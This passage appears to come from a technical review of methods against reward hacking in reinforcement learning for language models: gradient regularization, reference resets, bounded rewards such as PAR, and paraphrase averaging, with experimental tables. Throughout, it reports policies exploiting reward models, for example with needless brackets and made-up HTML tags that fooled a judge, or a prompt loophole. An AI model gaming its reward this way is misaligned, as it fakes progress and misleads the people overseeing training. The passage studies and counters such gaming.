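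Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hacked solution usually has poor solutions around it, so it does badly when the method averages over a neighbourhood, but they say direct evidence for this is still missing. The difference in sampling is another plausible explanation. GRPO samples tokens at random, so it occasionally produces a strange symbol, which training can then reinforce. The copies in evolution strategies always output their most likely token, so the symbol would have to become some copy's most likely output before it could earn any reward. The experiment changed both the smoothing and the sampling, so it cannot separate their effects.

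### Penalizing the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularization, which penalizes the length of the policy gradient so that training favors flat peaks. Each update needs two gradients. Training minimizes the loss $L = -J$.

1. The policy generates responses and the scorer rates them.
2. The trainer computes the gradient $g_1 = \nabla L(\theta)$.
3. It moves the parameters a little way in the direction that increases the loss, to $\theta + \varepsilon g_1$.
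4. It computes the gradient there, $g_2$, using the same responses and rewards.
5. It restores the original parameters and updates them with

$$g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}$$

The fraction measures how fast the gradient changes along its own direction. For small $\varepsilon$ it equals the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2$, so training minimizes $L + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

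The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, however sharp. The penalty still works because updates from random samples keep the policy slightly off the top. At a distance $d$ from a peak with curvature $h$, the gradient has length $hd$ and the penalty is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}h^2d^2$. Doubling the curvature therefore quadruples the penalty at the same distance.

In the maths experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so $g_1$ cancels out of the update and leaves $g_2$, apart from gradient clipping. The trainer computed the gradient at the disturbed policy and applied it to the original one. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), an older method from supervised learning, does the same but fixes the size of the disturbance.

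Reusing the responses introduces some bias, because the disturbed policy would have generated slightly different ones, but it keeps the added computing time small. In one set-up, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, while the second gradient lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

### From a flat peak to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues argue that the proxy reward is more accurate in flat regions, though a flat peak could still be the wrong peak. If small changes to the parameters barely lower the reward, small changes to the responses should barely lower it either, so similar responses will rarely get very different scores. If the true reward also changes only gradually, a large score difference between similar responses must be an error, and flat regions contain fewer errors of this kind.

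The proof treats a response as a point in continuous space and makes three main assumptions. The policy draws responses from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and its parameters can shift the mean in any direction. The slope of the proxy reward changes gradually. The true reward changes by at most $M$ points per unit of distance between responses.

Let $P$ be the share of response pairs that lie within distance $\delta$ of each other but have proxy scores more than $K$ apart, with $K > M\delta$. The Bradley-Terry loss of the proxy on the policy's own responses then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

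$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(M\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

Suppose that the true rewards of two nearby responses can differ by at most 0.5 points, and that a tenth of all pairs are nearby but have proxy scores more than 3 points apart. The excess loss is then at least 0.022. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

The inequality implies that a reward with many sharp differences is inaccurate, but a reward without them can be inaccurate too. A gentle bias towards length, for example, involves no sharp differences.

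The assumptions also fit language poorly, because the proof needs a distance between responses and text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it by closeness in meaning, but they concede that a maths problem may have a single correct answer, so a tiny change to a response can take the true reward from full to zero.

Ackermann and colleagues' measurements support the link more directly than the proof does. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. After the proxy reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the proxy's error on the policy's own summaries all declined together. In another run, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, strong gradient regularization brought the proxy's error below its starting value, which a KL penalty did not do.

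### Resetting the reference model

A simpler technique, *reference resets*, may also lead to flatter optima. This keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Liu and colleagues proposed resets in 2025 to stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward.

If every stage of training reached its exact optimum, resets would be the same as a weaker penalty. As with repeated rounds of selection and imitation, the effects of the stages multiply, so $i$ stages have the same optimum as a single stage with coefficient $\beta/i$. In the summarization experiments, however, resets usually did much better than a fixed reference, even with a tuned penalty. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary, in per cent:

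| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| Reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed coefficient matched the gold score reached with resets. Shrinking the coefficient on the schedule $\beta/i$ helped noticeably but did not close the gap. Resets therefore raised the best true reward that training reached, which is a stronger result than delaying the decline.

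Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to flatness. Ordinary gradient descent drifts towards flatter regions once the reward has levelled off, and each reset gives it another chance to do so. They also suggest that a new reference keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, which a weaker penalty towards the original model would not do. This second effect could help even if flatness did not change. Resets also took many more gradient steps.

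### How well gradient regularization worked

For the next experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano labeled preferences on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and Ackermann and colleagues trained reward models on the labels. The same judge then compared the final policies with reference responses. Its win rates, in per cent, were:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
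| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

In these experiments, gradient regularization replaced the KL penalty and did better at every model size. Across three runs of the whole pipeline at 1.5 billion parameters, its advantage was largest when the reward model was least accurate. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better. GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the labels and judged the results, so a policy that exploited one of its biases would appear to have improved.

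The maths experiments do not have this problem, because a program can check the answers. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, the policy got its correctness reward either from exact marking or from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The judge saw the right answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. Accuracy on new problems was, in per cent:

| | Exact marks, 0.5B | Exact marks, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
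|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The unregularized 1.5-billion-parameter policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Without regularization, policies learned to write unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which earned high scores from the judge. In the smaller model, the gradient grew just as the hacking began. Both observations are consistent with a sharp exploit that depends on unusual formatting.

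Gradient regularization prevented the collapse, though the policy still ended 8 points below the one trained with exact marks. Ackermann and colleagues had not tuned the KL coefficient (0.05) or $\gamma$ for the task, and a better KL coefficient might have narrowed the gap to gradient regularization. Only the 0.5-billion-parameter results are averages over several runs.

A KL penalty holds the policy close to the reference model's mix of accepted answers, whether that mix is good or bad. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies reward hacking under verifiable rewards, raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. Gradient regularization does not hold the policy to the reference model in this way.

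Gradient regularization also helped on MATH, where exact marking left no judge to fool. Without regularization, the policy's accuracy on the hardest fifth of question categories improved until step 250, then fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent by step 1,000. With gradient regularization, it kept rising, from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues describe the fall as a form of reward hacking. I would call it neglect of hard questions, since the policy was never rewarded for a wrong answer. The result suggests that some of the method's benefit comes from better optimization in general.

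### Exploits on flat ground

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could favor a flat but wrong peak. It could then even cause reward hacking, and the small gradient would be a false sign that training was going well. They did not see this in their experiments.

A later test shows how little protection flatness may give. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured true reward on problems without it:

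| | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (rank 5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Both flatness methods slowed the decline, but after two passes the policy could no longer solve the problems without the loophole. Gradient regularization also barely changed the highest true reward. This is probably because looking for a shortcut in the prompt is a simple strategy that works on every problem, so it needs no precise sequence of tokens and survives small changes to the parameters. However, Deng and colleagues did not measure whether the exploit was flat. They argue that these methods control the size or smoothness of updates but not whether the updates point towards the real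 task.

The study's own method restricts the direction of weight changes. A few steps of supervised training on clean data identify which directions of change in each weight matrix matter most for the task. During reinforcement learning, the trainer discards the part of the gradient outside the top few directions. This kept true reward steady, but it requires clean data and could block useful learning that the clean examples did not call for. The study is preliminary and covers one model and one kind of loophole.

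*Flat-RLVR* (2026) also applies sharpness-aware minimization to training with verifiable rewards. It does this to keep training from merely concentrating the policy on answers it already favored, so the paper does not settle whether flatness prevents exploitation.

### Why extreme scores matter

Another way to smooth a reward is to flatten the score once it gets high. The case for this is strongest when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Kwa et al. prove that a KL penalty can fail completely in that case.

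Their proof moves a small share of the policy's probability onto responses with enormous scores. Suppose the policy gives probability $p = 1/t$ to responses that score above $t$, and the reference model gives them probability $q$. This raises the average reward by at least about 1 point, since $1/t$ of the responses now score at least $t$. The KL distance from the reference is approximately

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} - p$$

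The result depends on how fast $q$ shrinks as $t$ grows:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL distance if $q = t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL distance if $q = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.992 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 0.999 |

Under the heavy tail, the policy has to move a shorter and shorter distance for the same gain in proxy reward, so even a severe KL penalty allows the gain. The other 99.99 per cent of responses stay the same, and the true reward hardly changes. Under the light tail, the required distance stays close to 1.

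Bounding the score prevents this. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy at KL distance $D$ from the reference can raise its average reward by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 0.08 at a distance of 0.013.

The bound has to apply to each score. Kwa et al. show that applying a bounded function to the *average* reward makes the problem worse. Once the average is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the KL penalty dominates. The best policies then reach a high average through a few extreme scores and otherwise stay close to the reference, without really improving.

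Current reward models may not need this protection. Kwa et al. searched for token sequences that Starling 7B, an open reward model, would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the starting model by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

### Bounding the score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bound each reward with a sigmoid:

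$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a response from the starting model to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's response would be preferred to the reference response. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). They usually averaged over ten reference responses, but one worked about as well.

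The curve is steepest where training starts, at a lead of zero, and flattens as the lead grows:

| Lead over the reference response | Shaped reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Suppose a real improvement raises the score by 2 points and an exploit then adds another 10, five times as much. Shaping reduces these gains to 0.38 for the improvement and 0.12 for the exploit. Adding independent noise to the score instead would leave the ratio at five to one.

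In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass over the prompts. DeepSeek-V3 then compared its responses with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-adjusted win rates were:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| WARM (averaged weights of five reward models) | 60.7% |
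| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rises with the running mean. As the policy exploits the reward model, the mean score goes up, so the maximum reward for the exploit rises too. Rescaling keeps rewards between 0 and 1 without a special curve and did nearly as well as PAR, so much of the benefit seems to come from the bound alone. But the win rates of rescaling and WARM fell when training continued for a second pass, while PAR's stayed high.

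The unshaped baseline was easy to beat because the KL coefficient was only 0.005. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also increased the win rate. The table compares policies at the end of a pass, and the unshaped one had collapsed long before then. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage is a longer period in which stopping training gives a good policy.

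They explain the stability partly by PPO's *critic*, the network that estimates its baseline. A critic has trouble fitting very large rewards, and its errors then distort the updates. Their theorem about the variance of the returns adds little support, because at their discount factor of 0.999 it only guarantees a variance below one million. The training curves are better evidence, because they show a much steadier critic loss under PAR.

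GRPO has no critic, which would also explain why shaping mattered less with it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68 to 52 per cent with the unshaped reward, and it fell to about 62 per cent with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward ended slightly ahead of PAR, at 84 per cent against 81.

Group normalization is probably part of the reason too, because dividing by the standard deviation can undo the flattening. If seven responses score 6 points above the reference and an eighth scores 7 points above it, shaping shrinks the eighth's lead over the others from 1 point to 0.002, but its normalized advantage is the same as it would be without shaping.

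### What a bound leaves unsolved

Applying a sigmoid to the reward doesn't change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher. An exploit that outscored a legitimate response before still does afterwards, and the policy can still learn it with enough training and a weak KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most $e^{10}$, about 22,000. With a coefficient of 0.005, the limit is $e^{200}$, which is too large to restrain the policy in practice.

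Bounding rewards does not always prevent exploitation. Verifier scores are already bounded, but they can still be exploited. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rewarding the word "python" destroyed the policy's accuracy even though no response could earn more than a correct answer.

A bound also does not help when errors depend on quality. Kwa et al. give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Responses with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all others are scored accurately. Although both distributions are light-tailed, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, because these are more common than responses with equally high true values. As the selected scores rise, the average true value therefore approaches 0, the same as for random responses. Applying a sigmoid would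 not change which responses are selected, because it preserves the order of the scores. Kwa et al. suspect that a dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

The curve's shape also matters. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probability tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8 and then became unreliable. At 0.8, the sigmoid still has 64 per cent of its maximum slope, so training still rewards the policy for moving into the unreliable range. A curve that levelled off sooner would reduce this incentive, but it would also give less reward for real improvements above that point.

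Extreme rewards sometimes reflect real differences in outcomes. Kwa et al. point out that a trading agent with bounded rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Averaging over paraphrases

A reward model can also be smoothed over its inputs, so that similar responses get similar scores. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators, perturbing both the generated image and the generator's parameters, and reports less reward hacking. Image training often follows the reward model's gradient with respect to the pixels, so a steep but meaningless slope in the score directly pushes the generator in the wrong direction. The policy gradient for a language model uses only the scores of finished responses, so the benefit there is less certain.

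For text, the natural disturbance is a paraphrase. A trainer could have another model rewrite each response $k$ times and use the average score:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y'_j)$$

where $y'_j$ is the $j$-th rewrite. If a stock phrase earns 2 unearned points and survives in one rewrite out of four, its average payoff falls to 0.5, while content that every rewrite preserves keeps its full value. Scoring one random rewrite each time would give the same expected reward with more noise. Either version reduces the payoff of exploits in the wording in particular, which noise on the score does not do.

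No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on rewards averaged over paraphrases of its responses. The closest evidence comes from robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that watch a robot and score its progress on a written instruction. Rewording the instruction could change which score was higher. Averaging scores over paraphrases of the instruction only partly reduced this problem and required several queries per evaluation. The paper also proposes a training penalty on score variance across paraphrases, which adds no queries when the model is used.

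Paraphrasing responses is feasible but imperfect. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite 400 responses with as little overlap in wording as possible. A manual check of 40 rewrites found 39 valid, and the one failure involved a question with a single correct answer. Another model flagged 9 of all 400 as possibly wrong. Averaging rewards over paraphrases would therefore suit open-ended writing better than maths or factual questions, where changing one word can make a right answer wrong.

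In open-ended writing, though, wording is part of quality. If the paraphraser tidies up clumsy prose, the reward no longer encourages the policy to write well. A faithful paraphrase also preserves any exploit in the content, such as flattery, false confidence or a long list of needless points.
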